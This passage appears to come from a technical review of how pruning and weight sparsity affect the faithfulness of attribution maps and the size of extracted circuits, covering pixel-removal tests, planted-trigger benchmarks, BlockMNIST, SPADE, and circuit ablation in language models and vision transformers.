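*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones because they restore secondary evidence from around the image early on. It prefers deletion because the first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts with a black one. So if pruning makes a map sharper, the deletion score may improve and the insertion score may get worse, even if the map describes the model just as well as before.

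Even reversing the order of removal can overturn a result. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by MoRF and by LeRF, replacing removed pixels with a constant colour and retraining the model. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. For example, a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients came last of four related methods by MoRF and first by LeRF. When they filled in the removed pixels by interpolation instead, the correlation rose to 0.61. They point out that the remaining disagreement may be legitimate, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and less good at finding the most important ones.

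Both of Suwal's studies use only MoRF. Adding LeRF would take little extra work and would help detect fragility. A fragile network loses accuracy quickly whichever pixels are removed first, so its maps seem better under MoRF and worse under LeRF. Truly better maps should score better on both.

### Separating the map from the model

The most informative experiment would swap the maps between the dense model and the pruned one. The researcher would test both models on the same photographs, removing pixels in three orders: one set by the model's own map, one set by the other model's map, and a control order that does not depend on the photograph.

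If the pruned model loses accuracy faster than the dense one with all three orders, and the gap is about the same each time, the steeper curve comes from the pruned model's fragility. If the pruned model's map works better than the dense model's map on both models, it probably either marks pixels that matter to any classifier of these photographs or benefits from being smoother. Srinivas and Fleuret's clearer gradient images may have marked such pixels. The claim that pruning makes gradient images more faithful would need each model's own map to work better on that model than the other model's map does, and the pruned model's map to come closer to its best possible score than the dense model's map comes to its own.

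The same model's map of a different photograph is a better control than a random order, because it has similar texture but marks the wrong places. A random order removes scattered dots, while a map may remove solid regions, and this difference matters given the bias that Song and colleagues found. Removing square patches instead of single pixels would further reduce the influence of smoothness.

The experiment needs a finetuned dense control and photographs that both models classify correctly with similar confidence. It should test 10% to 30% pruning as well as 70%, since the fragility in Zhang's models appeared only at 70%. It should also fill in removed pixels both with ROAD and with zeros, use both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, and remove pixels in both orders. ROAD doesn't require retraining at each level of removal, so most of the computation would go into training several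 dense and several pruned networks from different random seeds.

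## Planting a known answer and seeing whether the image finds it

Pixel-removal tests can show that one attribution map ranks pixels better than another, but nobody knows the correct ranking for an ordinary photograph. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the data or the model so that they know in advance which pixels determine the answer. They then check how much of the map falls on those pixels.

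Suppose a researcher trains a sparse and a dense classifier to answer "goose" whenever a small sticker appears in a picture of 10 by 10 pixels. The sticker, called a trigger, covers 9 of the 100 pixels. One way to score a map is to count how many of its nine brightest pixels lie on the trigger. The numbers for the two models are invented:

| Map | Brightest nine pixels on the trigger | Share |
|---|---|---|
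| Sparse model | 6 | 67% |
| Dense model | 4 | 44% |
| Random order | 0.81 on average | 9% |

A random map scores 9% on average because the trigger covers 9% of the picture. It gets four or more pixels right only about once in 300 pictures, so both models' maps clearly beat chance.

Another common score, the AUC, can reverse the order of the two models. It is the same measure as the AUROC for single units, but it compares the brightness of trigger pixels with that of other pixels and counts ties as half. Suppose six of the nine trigger pixels are the brightest in the sparse model's map, three other pixels come next, and the rest are black. The three black trigger pixels tie with 88 others, so the AUC is (6 × 91 + 3 × 44) / (9 × 91) = 0.83. In the dense model's map, four trigger pixels are the brightest, followed by five other pixels and then the remaining five trigger pixels. Its AUC is (4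 × 91 + 5 × 86) / (9 × 91) = 0.97.

The sparse model's map may still be correct, because the model may recognise the sticker from six of its nine pixels. The researcher knows where the trigger is, but not which parts of it each model uses.

### A digit beside a meaningless block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested plain gradient images in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, first on ordinary image collections and then with a planted answer. For the first test they developed DiffROAR, which extends the remove-and-retrain method. It keeps only the k% of pixels that the gradient image ranks highest, sets the rest to zero, and trains a new network on the result. It then does the same with the k% ranked lowest:

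DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% kept − accuracy with the bottom k% kept

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the dimmest pixels carry more information about the class than the brightest. For 18-layer and 50-layer ResNets given standard training on photographs, the score was negative whenever k was below about 40%. Small networks scored above zero on pictures of house numbers, but no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing.

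Networks did much better after adversarial training, in which they learn to classify images correctly despite small alterations chosen to cause mistakes. With 20% of the pixels kept, three other network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and roughly 15 after adversarial training. But the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images, so the two groups differed in more than their gradient images.

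DiffROAR assumes that the retrained networks use the same features as the original one. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a set of images in which they knew which region was informative. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same pattern of lines. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

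The ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of new images correctly, and blanking the null block almost never changed their answers. But the gradient images of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues proposed that gradient images highlight the null block because the digit appears in that position in other images, an effect they called feature leakage. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on a version of the data with the digit always at the top, and the gradient images then marked only the digit. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits. Leakage also occurred with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and two other methods.

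A simplified version of the data helps explain the difference. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is always (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Four of the five bright positions are empty in each input, and are bright only because the signal could have been there. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can learn a solution with this kind of gradient, and the ordinary networks they trained on these data did.

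Adversarial training rules out the simple sum. If each number may change by up to 0.35, lowering the first five by that much turns a sum of 1 into −0.75 and flips the answer. A network can prevent this by responding only to large values, for example by summing ReLU(x_i − 0.5) − ReLU(−x_i − 0.5) over the first five positions. If the signal is x1 = 1, only one of these ten ReLUs is active, and the gradient is zero except at x1.

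The example suggests that sparse weights alone would not stop leakage, although Shah and colleagues did not test sparse networks. The simple sum leaks even though it needs only five input weights. The version with thresholds needs ten, but it avoids leakage because most of its units are inactive, so sparse activations might help more than sparse weights.

### Is leakage a fault of the map or of the model?

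Blanking the null block rarely changed the predicted class, but it could still have changed the logits. Occlusion, one of the leaking methods, covers a patch of the image and measures how much the output changes. If its maps highlight the null block, covering parts of that block probably changed the output, so the maps may be partly right.

Later studies treat leakage as a problem with the model. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) uses BlockMNIST to measure reliance on irrelevant features and tests a training penalty meant to reduce it. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues define leakage as reliance on uninformative parts of the image. To correct it, they edit one layer's weights so that an image with the uninformative part produces the same activations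 as a clean version. They report success with as few as one clean example.

When comparing sparse and dense models, it would help to record how much blanking the null block changes the logits. If the change is small, a map that shows the null block as bright is misleading about what drove the decision, but if the change is large, the map has correctly revealed a weakness of the model.

### Pruning a network separately for each image

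Triggers like the sticker in the first example provided the main test of SPADE, a method from Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*. It prunes a copy of a trained network for one image before computing the attribution map:

1. Make many altered copies of the image by cropping it, changing its colours and covering parts of it.
2. Run the copies through the original network and record the inputs X and outputs Y of every layer.
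3. In each layer, find sparse weights W that make ‖WX − Y‖² as small as possible, so that the layer's outputs for this image stay nearly the same.
4. Compute the attribution map on the pruned copy.

SPADE prunes a separate copy of the network for each image, while the original stays dense and makes all the classifications. SPADE therefore tests whether sparsity helps explain a dense network, not whether a sparse network is easier to explain.

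An earlier study, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), removed whole units for each image. Removing about half of the units didn't change the output, but removing more than 80% eliminated important features and changed the output considerably.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues planted known answers by finetuning a 50-layer ResNet, already trained on ImageNet, on images with four different emoji added. They paired each emoji with a false label. For example, one emoji made the network classify red wolves as geese. The emoji produced the false label on 73% of test images. The study scored only images that the network had classified correctly without the emoji and assigned to the false class with it.

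SPADE raised the average AUC of ten attribution methods from 91.0% to 96.6%. Plain gradients had one of the largest gains, rising from 87.9% to 96.2%. A faster version, which takes about three seconds per image instead of 16 minutes, reached an average of 94.3%. Making only the network's last layer sparse, as in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, gave 91.5%.

The researchers chose how much to prune each layer by maximising this same kind of score on trigger images, which could have inflated the results. But a simple rule that prunes later layers more heavily, without tuning against the score, still raised the average from 90.1% to 93.5% on a similar set of images. The settings chosen on ImageNet also worked for networks trained on photographs of food, where the average rose from 83.5% to 95.3%.

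The gain depends on which image the network is pruned for. In another experiment, the average was 90.1% for the dense network and 95.6% after pruning for the image in question. It fell to 58.3% after pruning for another image of the same class and to 56.0% after pruning for 10,240 random images, close to the 50% expected by chance. The networks pruned for other images may no longer have responded to the trigger at all, in which case we wouldn't expect their maps to mark it.

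### The one trigger test of a sparse model

An appendix to the SPADE study reports the same test on a network that really was sparse, with 98% of its weights removed. The researchers compared it only with SPADE, but their main results include the dense network without SPADE, so all three can go side by side. These are AUC scores in percent:

| Attribution method | Dense | Dense with SPADE | 98% sparse |
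|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 87.9 | 96.2 | 90.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.6 | 96.1 | 88.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 95.7 | 97.1 | 88.9 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 98.0 | 98.4 | 95.6 |
| Average of nine methods | 91.0 | 96.3 | 89.4 |

The plain gradient image found the trigger somewhat better in the sparse network than in the dense one. Of the planted-answer results, this one most directly supports the claim that sparse networks have better gradient images. However, six of the nine methods did worse on the sparse network, and one of the three that did better gained only 0.1 points.

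This is weak evidence in either direction. It comes from a single sparse network, and the study does not report how accurate that network was or how often the triggers worked on it. The study also has no dense control with the same amount of training. The 2.7-point difference could come from variation between networks, from differences in accuracy, trigger success or amount of training, or from the selection of images.

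### Grids of photographs and artificial birds

Another way to plant an answer is to arrange photographs of different classes in a grid and compute the map for one class. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the correct cell. In a grid of four, a random map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their soft pullbacks on such a grid.

However, a network can respond to something in the wrong cell, so a low score does not prove that the map is wrong. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) removes this doubt with a version called DiFull, which connects each class output only to its own cell. Gradient-based methods score almost perfectly on it because the gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is exactly zero.

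DiFull can expose a faulty attribution method, but it is little help in comparing sparse and dense models. The zeros come from the wiring, so untrained networks would have them too, and plain gradients would score nearly perfectly for both models. The ordinary grid could reveal a difference, as long as the researcher first checks that blanking the other cells barely changes the logit.

Synthetic scenes allow more natural changes. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A computer can redraw the same bird without its beak, so there is no hole in the picture to fill. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such pictures are familiar to the network.

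One of their scores compares the brightness of the map on each part with the drop in the logit when that part is missing:

score = 1/2 + (average rank correlation) / 2

Suppose removing the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail lowers the logit by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the map ranks the parts in the same order but swaps the beak and wings, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the score is 0.95.

The correct answer here comes from the trained model itself, so it tells us more than knowing only how the researcher drew the bird. But removing parts one at a time can miss redundancy. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, its output may change little when one is removed, even though it uses both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats each part separately, which a real network may not do.

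FunnyBirds tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Explanation methods that work on any network consistently scored better on VGG-16 than on a 50-layer ResNet, so a comparison of sparse and dense models should use the same architecture for both. None of the 24 combinations included a pruned network, and no published study appears to have used either FunnyBirds or image grids to compare sparse and dense models.

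### Object outlines in ordinary photographs

Existing comparisons of pruned and dense networks use photographs in which people have outlined the objects, so the researcher knows where each object is but has not made the network depend on it.

Cassano and colleagues scored their pruned classifiers this way, using object outlines from the VOC2012 photograph collection. One score is the share of the map's total brightness that falls on the object. The other is the share of the map's N brightest pixels that fall on the object, where N is the number of pixels in the object, like the top-nine score for the trigger. If an object fills 40% of a photograph, a random map scores about 0.4 on both.

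Apart from the "sweet spots" after light pruning, the results depended on the type of network. In the two ResNets, scores stayed stable or rose as heavier pruning lowered accuracy. In the vision transformer ViT-B/32, Integrated Gradients scores generally fell, while attention map scores stayed stable. In Swin, another transformer, Grad-CAM scores were higher at 87.5% to 98.5% sparsity, but the other maps did not improve in the same way. Cassano and colleagues conclude that pruning generally makes the networks less interpretable.

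Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, removed about 97% of a convolutional network's weights and compared Grad-CAM maps only for correct predictions. The AUC for the object fell from 88.8% to 84.1%, and the share of maps whose brightest point lay on the object fell from 80.2% to 75.4%.

They took this to mean that pruned networks attend to the wrong parts of the image. If so, the maps may have become less plausible while remaining faithful. In one example from Cassano and colleagues, a ResNet at first classified a photograph of a fish as another kind of fish, then as a Komodo dragon after heavy pruning. The maps had shifted toward the fish's scales and a net, whose textures resemble reptile skin. A map that marks the net would score badly against the outline of the fish, but it could accurately show why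 the network made the mistake.

The pointing game, which scores a map by its brightest point, can also overrate maps in which many pixels tie for brightest. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) defines the score as hits divided by hits plus misses. Some maps give hundreds of pixels the same highest value, and common software counts a hit if any one of them lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) finds that choosing one of the tied pixels at random removes most of the advantage of two methods that colour whole regions evenly. Averaging all maps over the same 16-by-16-pixel cells also brings the leading methods closer together. This averaging would make a comparison between pruned and dense networks fairer if the pruned network's maps are smoother.

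### Showing that the model uses the planted cue

A planted cue is the correct answer only if the trained model depends on it. Researchers can test this by removing the cue and checking whether the output changes. If replacing the sticker with the original pixels lowers the probability of "goose" from 0.95 to 0.02, the model relied on the sticker. If the probability falls only to 0.90, a map that marks mainly the sticker is wrong, even if it scores well at locating the planted cue.

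Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use this kind of replacement in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They start with an image that contains a trigger and restore the clean image's pixels in the areas the map highlights. They also point out that shadows can cause problems in synthetic scenes, because an object affects pixels outside its outline.

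The trigger emoji might work on 80% of the images for the dense model but only 50% for the sparse one. A fair comparison scores both models on the images where the trigger works for both, and reports the two success rates. Adding a second emoji that has no effect on the label would help check whether a map is only tracing edges. Emoji have sharp edges, so such a map would highlight both.

Even a fair result may not carry over to natural images. A trigger is small and decides the class almost by itself, while the evidence for a real goose is spread over its neck, beak, feathers and perhaps the grass around it. In the SPADE study, the fast version of SPADE raised the trigger score from 90.7% to 93.9% for LIME, a method that covers regions of an image and fits a simple model to the results. On photographs without triggers, fast SPADE lowered LIME's insertion score from 73.2% to 65.4% and worsened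 its deletion score. Plain gradients improved on all three tests, so a gain on triggers can carry over, but each method needs its own check on natural images.

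## Ablating units and weights to test whether a decision is simpler

An attribution map shows which pixels affect a decision, but not how much of the network the decision involves. A model could rely on the nine pixels of a sticker and still combine them through thousands of units. To test whether sparsity makes decisions simpler, researchers compare sparse and dense networks by the size of the circuit that still reproduces a decision when everything else is ablated. Language models trained with sparse weights have much smaller circuits than dense ones, but pruned vision transformers do not. Both results depend on how researchers extract the circuit and what they count in it.

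### How to extract a circuit

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is a channel. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, while ordinary units process each token separately. Gao and colleagues treat every unit, every attention channel and every point where a layer reads or writes a channel as a node. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes.

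Even 100 nodes have more possible subsets than anyone could test, so Gao and colleagues let an optimiser find a good one:

1. Give each node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. Keep the node if the number is positive and ablate it otherwise.
2. Replace the activation of each ablated node with its mean over the training text.
3. Run the model on examples of one task and calculate the objective below.
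4. Adjust the numbers to lower the objective, and repeat.
5. Rank the nodes by their final numbers and keep just enough of them to reach a chosen loss.

objective = task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

The task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Gao and colleagues usually aim for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%. An on-off switch has no useful derivative, so the optimiser substitutes a smooth curve when it calculates gradients.

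The constant λ is the penalty added to the loss for each node. Suppose a circuit of 100 nodes has a loss of 0.10 and one of 40 nodes has a loss of 0.15. With λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.20 and 0.19, so the smaller circuit has the lower total. With λ = 0.0005, they are 0.15 and 0.17, so the larger one does. The size of a circuit therefore means little unless we also know how well the circuit performs.

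A good circuit should pass two tests, which Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, express as scores:

sufficiency = (margin with everything except the circuit ablated) / (margin of the whole model)

necessity drop = (margin of the whole model) − (margin with only the circuit ablated)

The margin is the average amount by which the logits of right answers exceed those of wrong ones. If the whole model has a margin of 4, the circuit alone has 3.6, and the model without the circuit has 0.5, then the sufficiency is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the necessity drop is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if the model can compute the same answer another way. Removing any large group of nodes may harm a model, so the necessity test also needs a control, such as ablating the same number of randomly chosen nodes.

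### Small circuits in weight-sparse language models

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The models had few nonzero weights and kept only about a quarter of their activations at each node location.

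A sparse model needed circuits with roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as a dense model with the same pretraining loss, averaged over the tasks. The circuits reached the target loss with all other nodes ablated, and ablating only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

Some of the circuits are small enough to read. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. In an early layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

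The bracket circuit allowed a stronger test because it predicted mistakes that nobody had yet observed. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make it use too many. Gao and colleagues found that the sparse model made both mistakes, and that long lists also caused errors in similarly capable dense models. This is better evidence than a low task loss because they tested the whole model on inputs not used to find the circuit.

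They studied only three circuits in this detail. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. A node is easier to explain if all that matters is whether it is on or off, so they also replaced each activation in a circuit with one of two values and measured the damage. With the total number of weights held constant, the damage was generally smaller in models with more nonzero weights. Greater sparsity therefore made circuits smaller but made their nodes harder to reduce to on and off.

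Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that mean ablation is a lenient test. Their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on another, randomly chosen input and swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent.

### A replication finds small circuits that mislead

An independent replication in February 2026 tested the same approach on models trained on simple English stories. It measured circuits in nodes instead of edges and used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. In the two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. In the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.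 Most of the size advantage therefore reappeared, even though a node count doesn't reflect that sparse models have fewer connections per node.

The replication then checked whether the circuits reflected what the original models did. One check used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is reassuring, but a circuit of 30 nodes is weak evidence that the model learned a rule, since pruning can find one that size for a rule the model had no reason to learn.

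Pruning can do this because choosing which nodes to ablate is a form of training. Earlier work found that a well-chosen mask can make even a network with random weights perform well on vision tasks. A randomization check would therefore also extract circuits from a copy of the model with scrambled weights, and compare their sizes and losses with those of the real model's circuits.

Pruning also changed what parts of the network did. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the sentence in the original model, but spread its attention evenly over all the words in the circuit. The circuit still worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on everything except names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original model. These circuits therefore show how the pruned model solves the task, which is different from how the original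 model solved it.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such sentences the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second rule. In 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 circuits reached the target loss on the pruning examples, but many of them generalised differently from the original model, giving the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

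The replication has limits as a test of the original study. It replaced ablated activations with zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a simple pronoun. The replication also tested the pruning procedure, so it provides little evidence about whether training with sparse weights makes a model easier to understand.

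### How LayerNorm lets a few units stand in for many

Part of the problem comes from LayerNorm, a step that keeps the activations in a transformer at a steady size. It subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. A simpler variant, which Gao and colleagues use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

scale = √((x_1² + x_2² + … + x_n²) / n)

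Suppose the residual stream has two channels. Ten nodes each add 0.3 to the first channel, which carries the answer, and other nodes add a total of 4 to the second. The channel values are then (3, 4). Their scale is √(25/2) ≈ 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). If we ablate nine of the ten answer nodes and most of the others, leaving (0.3, 0.4), the scale falls to 0.354 and the result is again (0.85, 1.13). The next layer receives the same numbers, so one answer node appears to have the same effect as ten.

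One remedy is to record the scale in the whole model and reuse it in the circuit. The first channel would then be 0.3 / 3.54 ≈ 0.08, which shows how much is missing. In the replication, reusing the scales made circuits much larger at the same loss. It did not reliably make them more faithful, since on the two-name task circuits from the larger model generalised better but those from the smaller model generalised worse.

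Zhang ran into a problem with fixed scales. Replacing activations with their means sometimes makes the list much larger than in the whole model, and dividing it by the small original scale then produces enormous values. Nine circuits collapsed to no nodes. Zhang therefore divides by the original scale or the current one, whichever is larger. This clamp prevents LayerNorm from amplifying the remaining nodes but still lets it shrink values that have grown.

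Circuits from dense models can depend more on rescaling than circuits from sparse ones. When Zhang fixed the scales of circuits that had been extracted with free rescaling, accuracy fell by 22.6 points in the dense vision transformer, 19.2 points after 70% pruning and 11.3 points after 90% pruning. Allowing free rescaling in both a sparse and a dense model therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift each circuit's final logits, and note that it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

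### Choosing ablations that are harder to pass

Ablating everything outside the circuit at once can hide parts that cancel each other. Suppose one part adds 5 to the output, another adds 3, and a third subtracts 3. Ablating the second and third parts together leaves the output at 5, so the first part seems sufficient. But ablating only the second lowers the output to 2, and ablating only the third raises it to 8, so both parts affect the output. An optimiser choosing among thousands of nodes has many chances to find combinations whose effects happen to cancel.

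One remedy is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. In the example, if each of the two outside parts has a 50% chance of being removed, the test detects a change half the time. But harmful combinations can be rare. If the output fails only when ten particular nodes are missing and ten others are present, random ablation produces this combination about once in a million attempts.

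An adversarial test searches for the most damaging combination of ablations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used such a search to split the weights of a small dense language model into simple components that add up to the original weights. Each input should need only a few components, and the output should stay about the same when the search removes any combination of the others, fully or partly. In their announcement of the paper, they write that the adversarial search seemed important for identifying which components really mattered, and they think this casts doubt on the circuits that most other methods find.

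The search for adversarial ablations needs limits, because otherwise it could break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise in a particular input. One safeguard is to use the same ablation for a whole batch of inputs. No published comparison of circuit sizes in sparse and dense models appears to have used adversarial ablations, so we do not know how much of the 16-fold difference would remain under them.

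A circuit trained on the correct answers can score well by fixing the model's mistakes or following a rule the model never learned. Zhang found an image version of the nonsense task, in which circuits trained on labels could learn to recognise one class using the logit of an unrelated class, with 92.9% accuracy on new images. Another safeguard is to train each circuit to match the model's own decisions, including the wrong ones, which removes this incentive.

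### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

Zhang used this target and the LayerNorm clamp to extract circuits for 100 ImageNet classes from the dense and pruned versions of DeiT-III. Each circuit only has to reproduce whether the model assigns an image to one class. The network has 74,160 nodes. Zhang replaced each ablated node's activation with its average over the evaluation images.

A circuit that gives up accuracy can be smaller, so Zhang compares circuits that match their own models equally well. Simple agreement would be misleading. If a model assigns the class to 10 of 100 images and a circuit never does, they agree on 90 images, although the circuit has found nothing. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

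κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the example, the expected agreement is also 0.90, so κ is 0. A perfect match scores 1. For each class, Zhang found the model whose circuit had the lowest κ and trimmed the other models' circuits to that level. The level averaged 0.69 across classes. For the American alligator, trimming reduced the dense model's circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

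The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100. After Wanda pruning, the circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, which is about 420 to 620 more nodes. The difference is small, but simpler decisions would have made the circuits smaller. Only about a third of the classes had smaller circuits after pruning. Magnitude pruning to 70% enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points. The finetuned dense control's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original network's, and those of the corresponding 70% pruned model were another 0.58 points larger, so pruning had an effect beyond finetuning.

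Pruned networks could also have larger circuits because they are fragile and need more intact nodes just to keep working. When Zhang mean-ablated a random tenth of the nodes, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned networks kept about half, and the 90% pruned ones kept almost none. To check whether fragility explained the larger circuits, Zhang replaced ablated activations with those from other images instead of averages, in 20 classes. The circuits of the 70% pruned model trained by distillation were still 1.09 points larger than the dense model's. At 90% pruning, the difference was only 0.18 points, well within the uncertainty. Fragility may therefore explain the larger circuits at 90% pruning, but probably not those at 70%.

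The measurements also depend on details unrelated to sparsity. When the optimiser always processed all the images of the class before any others, the distilled 90% model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's, compared with 1.46 points for the same classes in shuffled order. Removing the LayerNorm clamp changed the estimates for the two distilled models from slightly larger than the dense model's to slightly smaller, although chance could explain the smaller sizes. Because the measurements are this sensitive, and because there is only one trained network for each kind of pruning, the evidence that pruning enlarges circuits is weaker than the evidence that it does not shrink them substantially.

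Zhang also tested whether the circuits for different classes overlapped less after pruning. In the dense model, 2.66% of all nodes appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits. After pruning, the figure was between 2.82% and 3.11%, so the classes shared slightly more nodes.

### Why counting weights and counting nodes give opposite answers

The same pruned circuits look far simpler when measured by their number of weights. Suppose a decision uses ten units and each reads 100 others, so its circuit has 1,000 connections. If pruning removes 70% of the connections everywhere, about 300 remain, but the decision still uses ten units. The circuit has shrunk by more than a factor of three without any change in how the network is organised.

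Zhang's measurements follow this pattern:

| Model | Circuit's share of all nodes | Weights in the circuit, compared with dense | Circuit's share of the surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 15.0% | – | 22.8% |
| 70% pruned with Wanda, finetuned on labels | 15.8% | about 3 times fewer | 24.2% |
| 90% pruned with Wanda, finetuned on labels | 15.8% | about 9 times fewer | 24.9% |

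Removing 70% of the weights shrinks the network by a factor of 3.3, and removing 90% shrinks it by a factor of 10. The circuits lost a slightly smaller share of their weights than the network as a whole, so pruning did not concentrate the decisions in a smaller part of the remaining network.

Counting weights is useful because fewer connections leave less to trace. But the number of units is closer to the number of things a person has to name and understand, and calling a decision simpler usually implies that there are fewer of those. Gao and colleagues found a 16-fold difference in the number of edges, but part of that difference may come from having fewer connections throughout the network. The replication's node counts suggest that this is not the whole explanation, at least for the pronoun tasks.

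Ordinary dense models can also have compact circuits if we count only units. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Each of those neurons has many connections, so the same circuit would look large if we counted edges. Reporting both counts, along with each circuit's share of the surviving weights, makes it harder for a study to select only the more favorable count.

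### Putting the pruned weights back

The restoration test offers evidence that Zhang's circuits contain what a class really depends on. Pruning harms some classes more than others. If a class depends on its circuit, then most of the harm should come from the weights that pruning removed inside that circuit, and returning them should repair the class:

1. Remove 70% of the dense network's weights, with no finetuning afterwards.
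2. For one class, measure how far the average logarithm of its probability has fallen.
3. Return the removed weights whose input and output nodes both lie in that class's dense circuit, and measure again.
4. Repeat this with other weights as controls: weights from the circuits of other classes, weights between randomly chosen nodes, and weights from outside the circuit that lie in the same layers and have similar pruning scores.

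For example, if the average log-probability falls from −0.3 to −1.3 and restoration raises it to −0.4, restoration has undone 0.9 of the 1.0 drop, or 90%.

After Wanda pruning, restoring the weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, summed over 100 classes. Restoring the same or nearly the same number of weights in the controls never undid more than 42%. The restored weights were about 3.6% of those in the network's main layers. Accuracy on the American alligator class had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring its circuit's weights brought it back to 92%. After magnitude pruning, restoring the circuits undid 81% of the damage.

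Some classes had slightly fewer control weights from outside the circuit than intended, so Zhang ran another version with exactly equal numbers in every layer and range of pruning scores. The circuit's weights undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for the weights outside it. A harder comparison selected weights by importance scores computed from the class's own images, without using any circuit. The weights selected by the best of these scores undid 65%.

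This evidence is stronger than sufficiency alone because the optimiser found the circuits without any information about the damage from pruning. If a circuit worked only by exploiting the ablation method, we would not expect it to contain the weights that repair that damage. But Zhang tested restoration only with circuits from the dense model, so the circuits from the finetuned pruned models, which are the other half of the size comparison, lack this confirmation.

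### Why pruning and weight-sparse training may differ

Neither of the pruning rules Zhang used favors keeping the computation of one class separate from that of another. Weight-sparse training acts while the network is still learning, and it can also use a much wider network, whereas pruning is limited to the size of the existing one. Gao and colleagues found that increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made their models more capable and easier to break into small circuits.

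The two lines of research also differ in model, sparsity and task, and any of these could explain the difference in results. One used small language models with up to 99.9% of their weights at zero and asked them to choose between two tokens. The other used vision transformers with at most 90% of their weights removed and asked whether an image belonged to one class out of 1,000.

Sparse weight decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues, falls between pruning and sparse training. It starts from a finished dense model, like pruning, but it creates new units. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with a product of two matrices in which many entries are zero:

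W ≈ A · B

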